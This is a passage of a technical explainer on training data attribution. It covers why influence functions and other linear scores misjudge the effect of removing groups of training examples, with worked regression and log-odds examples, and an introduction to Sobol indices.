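# When Local Linear Attribution Misleads About the Effects of Training Data

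## What does a linear attribution score say about removing training data?

Training data attribution estimates how particular training data affected the behavior of a machine learning model. Such a model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that a loss (a number that is high when the model errs) is low over a large collection of examples. The same procedure applied to a different collection produces a different model. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications that include choosing better training data, tracing a fact to the documents behind it and paying the people who supplied useful data.

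Attribution requires expressing a model's behavior as a number, here called the behavior measure. It might be the loss on one test question, the log-odds that a classifier assigns to the right label, or the rate of harmful answers over a fixed set of prompts. Most methods then produce one score per training example. According to Deng and colleagues, people usually interpret the size of a score as the strength of the influence and its sign as the direction. Checking whether this interpretation holds when examples are removed requires retraining the model without them.

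### The removal effect

The removal effect of a set of training examples is the behavior measure of a model retrained without them by the same recipe, minus that of the original model. If the measure is a test loss, a positive removal effect means the model got worse without the examples, so they helped. Deleting a whole group at once is called a joint removal, and it needs a separate retraining run.

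Training uses random starting parameters and a random order of examples, so two runs on identical data give different models. No function of the data can predict this run-to-run noise, and *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows that it sets a minimum error for any attribution method. An experimenter can average over many random seeds to measure the removal effect for a training recipe, or fix the seed and the data order to measure it for one particular model.

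Nobody runs this experiment for every example in a large dataset, and it is slow even in a favorable case. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports training a small image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, one run per image takes about ten days, with no repeats to average out the noise. Testing every group of examples would take far longer, because n examples form 2ⁿ groups. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, notes that an exact division of credit would need that many retraining runs, which is infeasible for even tiny datasets.

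### From a weighted sum of losses to a score

The shortcut starts by giving every example a weight. Let training choose the parameters θ that minimize

w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ),

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i and wᵢ is its weight. Ordinary training has every weight at 1. Setting a weight to 0 deletes the example. The removal effect of example k is therefore the behavior measure f with wₖ at 0, minus f with all weights at 1.

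Now move wₖ only slightly. At the minimum the total loss has no slope in any direction, so

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ = 0,

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. The equation has to keep holding as wₖ changes. A little extra weight on example k adds a little of gₖ to the left side, and the parameters must shift to cancel it. How far they shift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which records how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. Differentiating the equation with respect to wₖ gives

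gₖ + H (dθ/dwₖ) = 0, and so dθ/dwₖ = −H⁻¹gₖ.

Where the loss curves steeply the parameters hardly move, and where it is flat they move a long way. The chain rule turns the parameter shift into a change in the behavior measure:

df/dwₖ = −∇f · H⁻¹gₖ.

This derivative is the influence function. It comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. Deletion changes the weight by −1, so the predicted removal effect is the same expression with the sign flipped, ∇f · H⁻¹gₖ. (Koh and Liang minimize an average instead of a sum, which makes deletion a change of −1/n. The prediction comes out the same.)

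H⁻¹ is hard to compute because the Hessian is so large. For the smallest GPT-2 language model, with 124 million parameters, the Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by solving Hs = ∇f for the single vector s, the inverse-Hessian-vector product, using iterative methods that only multiply H by a vector. Once s is computed, each training example requires one gradient and one dot product. For larger networks, a common choice is EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied to language models with 810 million parameters and more.

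Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits. They deleted each of the 500 highest-scoring training images in turn, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes. This setting is the most favorable for the method because the loss is convex, the model is fully optimized, and each deletion removes only one of 55,000 examples. Neural networks violate the first two conditions, which introduces computational errors of a different kind.

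Even where the derivative is exact, it describes a small change of weight, while deletion takes the weight from 1 to 0. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, describe the prediction as removing an infinitesimal weight from each point in a group and then extrapolating linearly to removing the whole group. The group's score is ∇f · H⁻¹ times the sum of the members' gradients, which equals the sum of the members' scores, so group scores are additive by construction. Quirke and colleagues state this as an assumption behind the methods in their library. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that additivity is "a consequence of the first-order approximation" and not a property of retraining.

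Linear attribution scores are appealing because, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one derivative taken at full weights yields a prediction for every possible subset. But n scores cannot represent 2ⁿ independent subset effects. Whatever the data, the predicted effect of removing two examples together is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one, so the predicted interaction between them is always zero.

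### An average of 100 numbers

The extrapolation error appears even in a model with one parameter θ, trained on 100 numbers xᵢ with average m. Training minimizes the sum of the losses ½(θ − xᵢ)², so the best θ is m. The behavior measure is θ itself.

The first case is removing one number, xₖ. The gradient of its loss at θ = m is m − xₖ. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 100, and the linear estimate of the removal effect is (m − xₖ)/100. The other 99 numbers add up to 100m − xₖ, so their average is (100m − xₖ)/99, and the true effect is this average minus m, or (m − xₖ)/99. The linear estimate is 99/100 of the true effect, or 1% too small. If the average is 50 and the removed number is 149, the average falls by 1 and the linear estimate is a fall of 0.99, close enough for most purposes.

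If we now remove 50 numbers whose mean is m + d, their scores add up to −50d/100, which predicts that the mean will fall by 0.5d. But the remaining 50 numbers must average m − d, because all 100 average m. The mean therefore falls by d, twice the predicted amount.

For k removed numbers the predicted shift is kd/100 and the actual one is kd/(100 − k), where d is always the gap between the removed numbers' mean and the overall mean:

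| Numbers removed | Predicted shift | Actual shift | Predicted as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01d | 0.0101d | 99% |
| 10 | 0.10d | 0.111d | 90% |
| 50 | 0.50d | 1.00d | 50% |
| 90 | 0.90d | 9.00d | 10% |

The error comes from the Hessian. The formula divides by 100, the total curvature from all 100 numbers, but after the deletion only 50 numbers remain to supply curvature. The example has no other source of error, because the losses are exactly quadratic, training reaches the exact minimum, there is no noise, and the derivative is exact. Koh and colleagues prove that for quadratic losses like these, recomputing the Hessian on the remaining data and taking one corrected step (a Newton step) removes the parameter error. This requires a new inverse for every group, so one set of scores no longer works for all of them.

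### Other scores that add up

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that does not use the Hessian. TracIn follows the test loss through training and credits each drop to the example used at that step. For a small step of size η, the drop is roughly η times the dot product of the test example's gradient and the training example's gradient. Tracking every step would require replaying the run, so the practical version sums this product over a few saved checkpoints. In the idealized version, the scores of all training examples sum exactly to the fall in test loss between the start and end of training. The scores do not measure the effect of removing an example. Pruthi and colleagues defend this choice by noting that when a dataset contains near copies of an example, deleting one copy will probably do nothing,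 although the copies together matter. Using a TracIn score to predict the effect of removal requires an assumption that is not in the method's derivation.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates a neural network with a logistic regression, a model for which statisticians already had a good deletion formula. It replaces the network's output with a linear approximation around the trained parameters and shortens each example's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. It then applies the deletion formula, averages over several models trained on random subsets, and sets small scores to zero. TRAK drops the formula's denominator, which corrects for how strongly a point pulls the fit toward itself, because it had little effect in tests. For the average of 100 numbers, the same correction divides the estimate by 0.99, which makes the estimate exact when one number is removed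 but barely improves it when 50 are. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis of models with fewer parameters than examples, finds that the linear approximation of the network adds substantial error but still separates highly influential points from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can lose that separation too.

A datamodel is a function fitted to retraining results, without using derivatives. It predicts the behavior measure from a list of which examples were in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, recorded how confidently each one classified each test image, and fitted a linear regression with one coefficient per training image. A coefficient is roughly the average difference an image makes when a random half of the others is present, whereas an influence function is a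 slope at the full dataset. The predictions correlated above 0.99 with the expected outputs of models trained on fresh random subsets. But a linear datamodel still predicts by summing the coefficients of the images present, so it can only average over interactions between them. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an accurate reference that usually takes too much computation to use.

### The linear datamodeling score

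Park and colleagues also introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the test researchers now use to judge all of these methods. Researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and retrain on each. They add up the scores of the examples in each subset, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the measured outcomes. A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means no relation. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each, and averaged the result over 2,000 test examples.

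Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, against 400 retrained models:

| Method | How it gets its scores | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | exact derivative through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | approximate derivative through a few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | influence function at the final model, approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

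The gaps are large, but an LDS reflects the test set-up as much as the method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC, also on GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, with scores averaged over ten models and five retraining runs per subset.

They also work out the effect of run-to-run noise, which can be partly responsible for a mediocre LDS. Let λ be the variance from random seeds divided by the variance from the choice of subset. When results are averaged over R runs per subset, noise multiplies the ordinary correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10 the median λ was 3.43, so with five runs per subset a flawless predictor would reach only about 0.77. On GPT-2, where λ was 0.39, it would reach about 0.96.

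A high LDS can also overstate a method's accuracy, because the LDS compares only the order of predicted and actual effects. For the average of 100 numbers, removing any 50 causes exactly twice the predicted change, but the LDS is still 1 because the predictions are in the right order. The LDS does not measure whether a method captures interactions between examples, either. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS evaluates only additive scores, so two models of the data that assign the same score to each example but disagree about groups get the same LDS.

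### Ranking, predicting and declaring harmless

Ranking examples is the least demanding use of an attribution score. Someone debugging a model wants to know which examples to read first, and an error that shrinks every score by the same factor doesn't change the order. There is fairly good evidence that linear scores are useful for ranking. After Pruthi and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, more than 80% of those images ranked in the top fifth by TracIn score, compared with less than half by influence functions. For groups, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 subsets of each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and deliberately made many of them coherent so that the linear estimate would do badly. In logistic regression, predicted and actual effects still had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues had not expected this, and their counterexamples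 show that it need not hold in general.

Rankings based on these scores can be wrong. Removals of different sizes can be ranked in the wrong order. Among the 100 numbers, removing 10 with a gap of 6 has a larger predicted effect than removing 50 with a gap of 1 (0.6 against 0.5), but a smaller actual effect (0.67 against 1). The highest-scoring examples also may not form the most influential group, because picking them by individual score ignores interactions among them, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes. A ranking may also hold only for a single training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic and scored blocks of text over short stretches of training. Within a run, the scores predicted the effects of retraining well, with an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99 in four stretches of 100 steps. But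 across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at 0.09 or less.

Some benchmarks test only ranking. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the LDS from retrieval benchmarks, which check whether a method ranks known supporting examples at the top. A good retrieval result provides no evidence about the size of any removal effect.

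Attribution scores have a much weaker record of predicting the size of a removal's effect. The groups that Koh and colleagues removed mostly had larger effects than the scores predicted, with large absolute and relative errors. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them against true losses, because the predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions needed no rescaling and were almost exact when a random 1% of the data was removed. They became less accurate as the share rose toward 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attributed to curvature, since even an exact derivative gives only a linear approximation. A predicted removal effect is therefore trustworthy only near a removal size at which someone has checked the prediction by retraining.

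Declaring data harmless is the boldest use of a linear score and the one it supports least. A score near zero means that the behavior measure is flat at full weight, but it may not stay flat as the weight is reduced. In the example of the 100 numbers, suppose the behavior measure is the squared distance between θ and the original average m. This distance is at its minimum when θ = m, so all 100 scores are exactly zero, yet removing 50 numbers whose mean is m + d raises it from 0 to d². Near copies can also make data look harmless, because removing one copy has little effect while the others remain. One influential point can also hide another, which statisticians call masking. A good LDS does little to rule out these errors. If the training set contains ten copies of a document, a random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in a thousand draws, so a test on 100 random halves has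 only about a 9% chance of removing all ten together at least once.

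## Why can removing a group differ from the sum of its members' effects?

A linear score is the first-order term of a Taylor series, which approximates a function near one point from its derivatives at that point. The higher-order terms contain the curvature and the interactions that the score leaves out.

### The second-order expansion

Let f(w) be the behavior measure of the model that training produces when the examples have weights w₁, …, wₙ. Removing a group takes the weight of every member from 1 to 0, so the removal effect is

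−Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ + ½ Σ ∂²f/∂wᵢ² + Σ ∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ + remainder,

where the first two sums run over the members, the third runs over pairs of members, and all derivatives are taken at full weights. The first sum is the linear prediction. The second holds the diagonal terms, which record how an example's own slope changes as its weight falls. The third holds the off-diagonal terms, which are interactions: they record how example i's slope changes when example j loses weight.

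*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) shows how to compute such terms to any order when the trained parameters vary smoothly with the weights. The error from stopping at a given order depends on how large the next derivative gets between the full weights and the reduced ones. For the linear approximation, *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018) proves that the error is at most a constant times δ², where δ measures the size of the reweighting, so doubling δ quadruples the bound.

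Interactions tend to dominate this error because a group of k examples has k diagonal terms but k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The average of 100 numbers shows the proportions. For k removed numbers whose mean lies d above the overall one, the exact fall of kd/(100 − k) expands to

d × [k/100 + (k/100)² + (k/100)³ + …].

With 50 numbers removed, the linear term is 0.5d and the second-order term adds 0.25d, of which 0.005d comes from the diagonal terms and 0.245d from the pairs. The true fall is d, so higher-order terms account for the remaining 0.25d. With 90 removed, they account for most of the fall, since the first two terms reach 1.71d and the true fall is 9d. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) finds the same scaling for trained models in general. The second-order coefficient grows as the square of the fraction removed, so it is negligible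 for one example in a large dataset but can be large for a group.

If the third derivatives of the losses are negligible, the interaction between examples i and j is

∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = uᵢ · Fuⱼ + ∇f · H⁻¹(Hᵢuⱼ + Hⱼuᵢ).

Here uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ is the parameter shift that the linear estimate predicts for deleting example i, F is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavior measure, and Hᵢ is the curvature that example i's own loss contributes to the Hessian. The first part comes from the behavior measure. If the measure is curved, two parameter shifts that each barely change it can change it a lot when combined. The second part comes from training, because deleting example j removes curvature and lets the parameters move further when example i is also deleted. Koh and colleagues split the error of influence functions in the same way. Heo and colleagues' estimator adds only the first part, and Basu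 and colleagues' estimator adds only the second.

For some behavior measures, the second-order term is the first nonzero one. When 50 numbers are removed, for example, that term predicts a squared distance from the original average of 0.25d², but the true value is d². The training loss behaves the same way, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. Training has already minimized that loss, so every example's score is zero.

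### Deleting a group from a linear regression

In least-squares regression, the series adds up to an exact formula. The model predicts xᵢ · θ for an example with input xᵢ, and the loss is half the squared error, so the Hessian H is the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The formula depends on leverage, hᵢ = xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly a data point pulls the fit toward itself. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes it as a measure of whether an input is an outlier among the other inputs. Leverage does not depend on the label. Leverages sum to the number of parameters, so with p parameters and n examples the average is p/n.

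Now delete a group. Stack its inputs as the rows of a matrix X, let r be the trained model's errors on the group (prediction minus label), and let e be the errors that the retrained model makes on the same examples. At the new parameters the gradients of the remaining examples sum to zero, so the gradients of all the examples sum to Xᵀe. At the old parameters that full sum was zero. The difference between the two sums is H times the parameter shift, and so

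θ_new − θ_old = H⁻¹Xᵀe.

The influence function gives the same expression with r in place of e. It uses the errors of a model that has already fitted the group, and those errors are too small because the group pulled the fit toward itself. Multiplying both sides by X gives e − r = Me, where M = XH⁻¹Xᵀ is the group's leverage matrix. Its diagonal holds the members' leverages, and its other entries, the cross-leverages, measure how strongly one member pulls the prediction for another. Solving for e gives e = (I − M)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The exact effect on the prediction for a test input x is therefore

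x · H⁻¹Xᵀ(I − M)⁻¹r.

Hu and colleagues prove this formula and show that it becomes the influence function when the factor (I − M)⁻¹ is left out. The factor expands to I + M + M² + …, and each further power of M adds one order of the Taylor series. For a single example, the factor is 1/(1 − h).

A regression with four points shows how much the factor can matter. The model is a line through the origin, y = θx. Two points lie at x = 1, y = 0, and two identical points lie at x = 2, y = 10. The Hessian is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so each of the identical points has leverage 4/10 = 0.4. The fitted slope is 4, so the line passes through y = 8 at x = 2 and falls 2 below each of the identical points. The linear score of each, u in the table, is a change in slope of 2 × (−2)/10 = −0.4.

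| Effect of removing both identical points | In units of u | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of linear scores | 2u | −0.80 |
| Sum of exact single removals | 3.3u | −1.33 |
| True joint removal | 10u | −4.00 |

All four entries of M are 0.4, so M multiplies two equal errors by 0.8 and (I − M)⁻¹ multiplies them by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Refitting the line without the two identical points confirms this factor, since the slope becomes 0 and the error at each point rises from 2 to 10.

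The middle row shows that knowing the exact effect of each single removal would not be enough to predict the effect of removing both copies. Deleting one copy lowers the slope only from 4 to 3.33, because the other copy still pulls the line up. The remaining copy now has leverage 4/6, or 0.67, and deleting it lowers the slope by another 3.33, five times as much as the first deletion did. The Taylor series also converges slowly, giving 3.6u after two terms and 8.9u after ten.

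Hu and colleagues show that removing c identical points of leverage h together has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. This ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. When h is tiny, the ratio is close to c, so summing the individual effects is accurate. For example, removing ten copies with leverage 0.001 has 10.09 times the effect of removing one. Duplication alone therefore causes little error. The sum becomes inaccurate when the copies supply most of the data about some direction in parameter space or, as Koh and colleagues put it, when few other points remain in the direction of the removed ones. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, find that additive estimates can fail even in regressions with one input and an intercept. One arrangement they study has a small clump of points far from the rest.

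Classifiers have a similar correction. In logistic regression, an example's leverage is h = p(1 − p) x · H⁻¹x, where p is the predicted probability, and the same 1/(1 − h) factor gives a good approximation for a single deletion. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trained logistic regressions on five image, text and audio datasets and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Influence functions usually underestimated the effects of these removals. They became less accurate as the number of examples fell relative to the number of parameters, which is when leverage is high. Strong regularization, a penalty on large parameters, made them accurate again because it adds curvature that remains after any deletion.

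Leverage also helps explain why linear scores are better at ranking groups than at predicting the size of their effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that if all examples have similar leverage, every score is too small by about the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In their task of telling cats from dogs, the factor varied with how they chose the groups, and the ranking was wrong too.

Unequal leverage can also reverse the sign of a prediction. Suppose a group has two members that affect separate parameters, one with a score of +1 and leverage 0.9, the other with a score of −2 and leverage close to 0. The scores add up to −1, but the true effects are 1/(1 − 0.9) = +10 and about −2, which add up to about +8. Koh and colleagues construct groups of this kind on synthetic data, where the influence function and the corrected estimate have opposite signs. Cross-leverage can also cause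 what Hu and colleagues call cancellation, where two removals each raise the behavior measure, but removing both raises it less than removing one of them.

### Redundant and complementary data

Removing one of several redundant training examples changes little because the others can replace it, so removing them all has a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals. Complementary examples produce an effect only together, so removing any one of them eliminates that effect. Adding up the separate removals counts the same loss several times, so the sum is larger than the effect of removing the whole group.

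*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses a task with both redundant and complementary groups of training data. Small transformers learn chains of arithmetic steps, such as starting from 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 in turn to reach 16. Groups that teach the same step are redundant, and groups that teach different steps of one chain are complementary. In one idealized version, a question needs two steps, and three groups teach each step. Deleting any one group has no effect, so the effects of the six single removals sum to zero. Deleting all three groups that teach the first step makes the model fail the question, and then deleting the other three has no further effect. Multiplying the sum of single effects by a constant can't correct it, because the sum is zero. A polynomial that describes the outcome exactly needs a term that involves all six groups.

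The retraining results from this task suggest that fitting an additive model to more retraining runs doesn't make it much more accurate either. With 24 groups, doubling the number of retrained models from 512 to 1,024 lowered the normalized squared error of a linear datamodel only from 0.687 to 0.669. On the same runs, the error of a datamodel with pairwise terms fell from 0.467 to 0.348.

In ordinary classification, whether two examples are redundant depends on their labels. For logistic regression, with the test loss as the behavior measure, Heo and colleagues prove that the interaction due to the measure's curvature is

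(pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) × (similarity of the two inputs),

where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is the label, 0 or 1. The similarity is an inner product that weights directions by their effect on the test loss. Two similar inputs with the same label have a positive product and are redundant. Two similar inputs with different labels have a negative product and are complementary, because together they show the model where the boundary between the classes lies.

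Redundancy makes linear scores understate the effect of removing data and overstate the effect of adding more of it. The linear term changes sign between removal and addition, but the second-order term keeps the same sign because it depends on the square of the step. In the four-point regression, the scores predict that adding two more copies of the point at x = 2 will raise the slope by 0.8, but it rises by only 0.44, to 4.44. The scores therefore overstate addition by a factor of 1.8, after understating removal by a factor of 5. Koh and colleagues note this reversal for groups in general. Someone who used such scores to judge a batch of harmful documents would tend to underestimate the benefit of deleting them and overestimate the damage from adding a similar batch.

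When documents are complementary, adding up the effects of removing each one overestimates the effect of removing them all. If a model needs three documents to answer a question, removing any one of them loses the answer. The three single removals then add up to three lost answers, but removing all three together loses only one. A linear score can be too high or too low in this case because it depends on the slope at full weight, not on the effect of removing a document entirely.

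Redundancy can also damage rankings. The regression formula alone would not predict this, because near copies that share a small score should still rank above unrelated documents with a score of zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports an experiment in which a language model with about 4 billion parameters learned invented functions, each from between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. Recall was the share of a function's N documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked. As N rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The paper traces much of the problem to the relevant words, whose small contributions disappear when a method averages over the whole document. These contributions are small partly because the model has already learned the words.

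### Saturation and the choice of behavior measure

A probability can't rise above 1, so once a model is confident, more evidence hardly changes the probability. Suppose a model trained without a group of 1,000 documents gives a harmful answer with log-odds of −5. Log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability, so p is 0.007. Each document adds 0.01 to the log-odds. Training on all 1,000 raises the log-odds to +5 and the probability to 0.993.

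The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.0066 at the trained model. Each document's linear score is therefore a drop in probability of 0.01 × 0.0066, or 0.000066. The 1,000 scores add up to about 0.07, but removing all the documents lowers the probability by 0.99.

| Documents removed | Log-odds afterward | Predicted fall in probability | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
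| 100 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 1,000 | −5 | 0.066 | 0.987 |

Retraining without each document in turn would not reveal the problem, because the exact single effects also add up to 0.07. Examining pairs one at a time would not reveal it either, because the interaction within any pair is less than a millionth. But there are 499,500 pairs, and together they add 0.33 to the predicted fall, bringing the second-order prediction to 0.39. The third-order term raises it to 1.46, which is impossible because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. Adding more terms does not make the prediction converge, because the series for this curve converges only for changes in log-odds smaller than about 5.9, and removing all the documents changes the log-odds by 10.

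Measuring the log-odds themselves removes the error. Each document then has a score of 0.01, the scores sum to 10, and the prediction for removing all of them is 5 − 10 = −5, which is exactly right. Log-odds of −5 correspond to a probability of 0.007. Estimating an average rate over many prompts requires predicting the log-odds for each prompt and converting each prediction to a probability before taking the mean.

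The effects of real documents may not add up exactly on any scale, but there is evidence that they come closer to doing so in log-odds than in probabilities. Park and colleagues chose log-odds as the output for TRAK to predict because linear datamodels approximate them well, both in experiments and in theory. Ilyas and colleagues also used a heuristic to choose their output, which was the margin by which a classifier scores the correct class above the others.

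Using log-odds removes only the error that comes from squeezing evidence into the range from 0 to 1. The four-point regression has no such squeezing, yet its linear prediction is still too small by a factor of 5. Scores for the log-odds will also be close to zero if the model learns everything from the first 100 documents and the next 900 add nothing to the log-odds.

A related choice is which loss to use on the training documents. Language models train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows that the gradient of cross-entropy equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds. For a token the model predicts with probability 0.993, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore about 150 times smaller. When the question being explained has a one-token answer, the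 factor from that answer is the same for every training document, so it doesn't change their ranking. Within the training documents, the factor varies from token to token and gives the least weight to the tokens the model has learned best.

Switching to log-odds gradients made a large difference in a retraining test on an existing fact-tracing benchmark. The researchers removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained, and measured the drop in accuracy on the corresponding facts. When they removed the most documents, the drop for TRAK's choices rose from 8% to 40% with the switch. This is good evidence for better rankings, but weaker evidence about the size of predicted effects. The influence function's derivation requires the gradient of the training loss, so a score that uses a different loss is no longer the derivative of the result of retraining.

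### Jumps between solutions and pass/fail measures

Every term in the Taylor series describes the neighborhood of one trained model. Suppose the training loss has two valleys, and that 51 of 100 examples have a lower loss in valley A while 49 have a lower loss in valley B, all by the same margin. Training that finds the lowest point ends in valley A. Deleting any one of the 51 doesn't change that, but deleting three of them makes B the lower valley, by 49 to 48, and the retrained model may behave quite differently. Derivatives of any order at the bottom of A describe how that minimum moves and carry no information about behavior in B.

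Giordano and colleagues exclude such jumps by assuming that the solution changes smoothly all the way from the old weights to the new ones. This assumption is not guaranteed to hold for neural networks. Heo and colleagues give this as a reason not to expand the trained parameters to second order in the weights, and Basu and colleagues found that neither first-order nor second-order estimates were good across groups in deep networks. For their neural network, Hu and colleagues average the removal effect over five random seeds. Averaging can turn a sudden jump into a gradual change in how often training ends in each valley, but a derivative taken inside one valley still misses that change.

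Pass/fail measures cause a similar failure even when the parameters change smoothly. Suppose the behavior measure is 1 if the model's most likely answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Tiny changes in the data weights almost never change that answer, so the derivatives of every order are zero and every example appears to have no effect, even if removing a group would flip the answer. A rate of harmful answers has the same problem if the evaluator takes only the most likely answer to each prompt. Averaging the model's probability of a harmful answer across prompts gives a smooth measure.

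The usual remedy is to score the continuous quantity behind the verdict. Huang and colleagues study conclusions that depend on the sign of a regression coefficient. They estimate how much a removal would change the coefficient and check whether that is enough to flip its sign. In the example of the 1,000 documents, the harmful answer stops being the more likely one when the log-odds fall from 5 to 0, which takes 500 removals at 0.01 each. If the scores were off by 10%, the predicted tipping point could be anywhere from about 455 to 556 removals. For removals in that range, a small error in the predicted log-odds can therefore make the predicted verdict wrong.

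## What do Sobol indices measure that a local score does not?

A linear score describes how the behavior measure responds to small changes around the full training set. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once over their whole range and measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each one. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are the best-known measure of this kind. Engineers apply global sensitivity analysis to simulators, and *Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives the examples of climate projections, the lift on an aircraft wing and the predicted effects of a malaria eradication strategy.

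To apply Sobol indices to training data, we split the training set into k groups and include each group independently with probability p. We then train a model on the included groups and record the behavior measure. Let zᵢ be 1 if group i is included and 0 if it is not, and let f(z) be the measure averaged over random seeds to remove run-to-run noise. The indices divide up the variance in f(z) that comes from randomly including different groups.

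### Splitting the variance

The idea comes from agricultural experiments. Owen illustrates it with hypothetical yields for four potato varieties and three fertilizers, with an overall average of 123 kg. The third fertilizer raises the yield by 19.4 kg on average, and the third variety lowers it by 17.6 kg. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 124.8 kg, but the yield listed for that combination is 111.9 kg. The difference of −12.9 kg is the interaction between that fertilizer and that variety.

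Hoeffding in 1948, Sobol' in 1969, and Efron and Stein in 1981 all used the same split for general functions of independent inputs. For two groups of data, A and B, it is

f(z) = f₀ + f_A(z_A) + f_B(z_B) + f_AB(z_A, z_B).

Here f₀ is the average of f over all coin flips. The term f_A(z_A) is the average of f over the draws with that value of z_A, minus f₀, and f_B works the same way. The term f_AB is whatever remains. With more groups, every set of groups has its own term, which is the average of f over all the groups outside the set, minus the terms of the smaller sets inside it.

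Each term apart from f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Of two different terms, at least one has an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input first makes their product zero too. This step needs the coin flips to be independent. It removes all the cross terms from the variance, which leaves

Var(f) = V_A + V_B + V_AB,

where each V is the variance of one term. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, define the two indices that people usually compute. The first-order index S_A = V_A/Var(f) is the share of the variance that A explains alone. The total index T_A = (V_A + V_AB)/Var(f) is the share that involves A in any way. With more groups, it includes every term that has A in it.

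Because each group is either in or out, both indices can be written in terms of removal effects. Let D_A be the removal effect of A while the other groups stay at some setting, with some in and some out. D_A can differ from one setting to the next. Taking means over random settings of the other groups,

S_A = p(1 − p) × (mean of D_A)² / Var(f),

T_A = p(1 − p) × mean of (D_A)² / Var(f).

The difference T_A − S_A is therefore proportional to the variance of D_A. The total index exceeds the first-order index to the extent that the effect of removing A depends on what else is in the training data. A local score estimates D_A only for the setting where every other group is present, so it can't be used to tell whether D_A would be different if some of those groups were absent.

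A total index of zero means that removing A changes nothing in any setting the coin flips can produce. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) also describes the total index as the relative squared error of the best approximation to f that leaves A out. A total index near zero is therefore much better evidence that a group is harmless than a linear score near zero.

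### A cap on every additive predictor

The variance decomposition gives an upper limit on how well any additive predictor can fit f, whether it is a linear datamodel or a sum of attribution scores.

Since zᵢ takes only two values, the first-order term of group i is a straight line in zᵢ:

fᵢ(zᵢ) = βᵢ(zᵢ − p),

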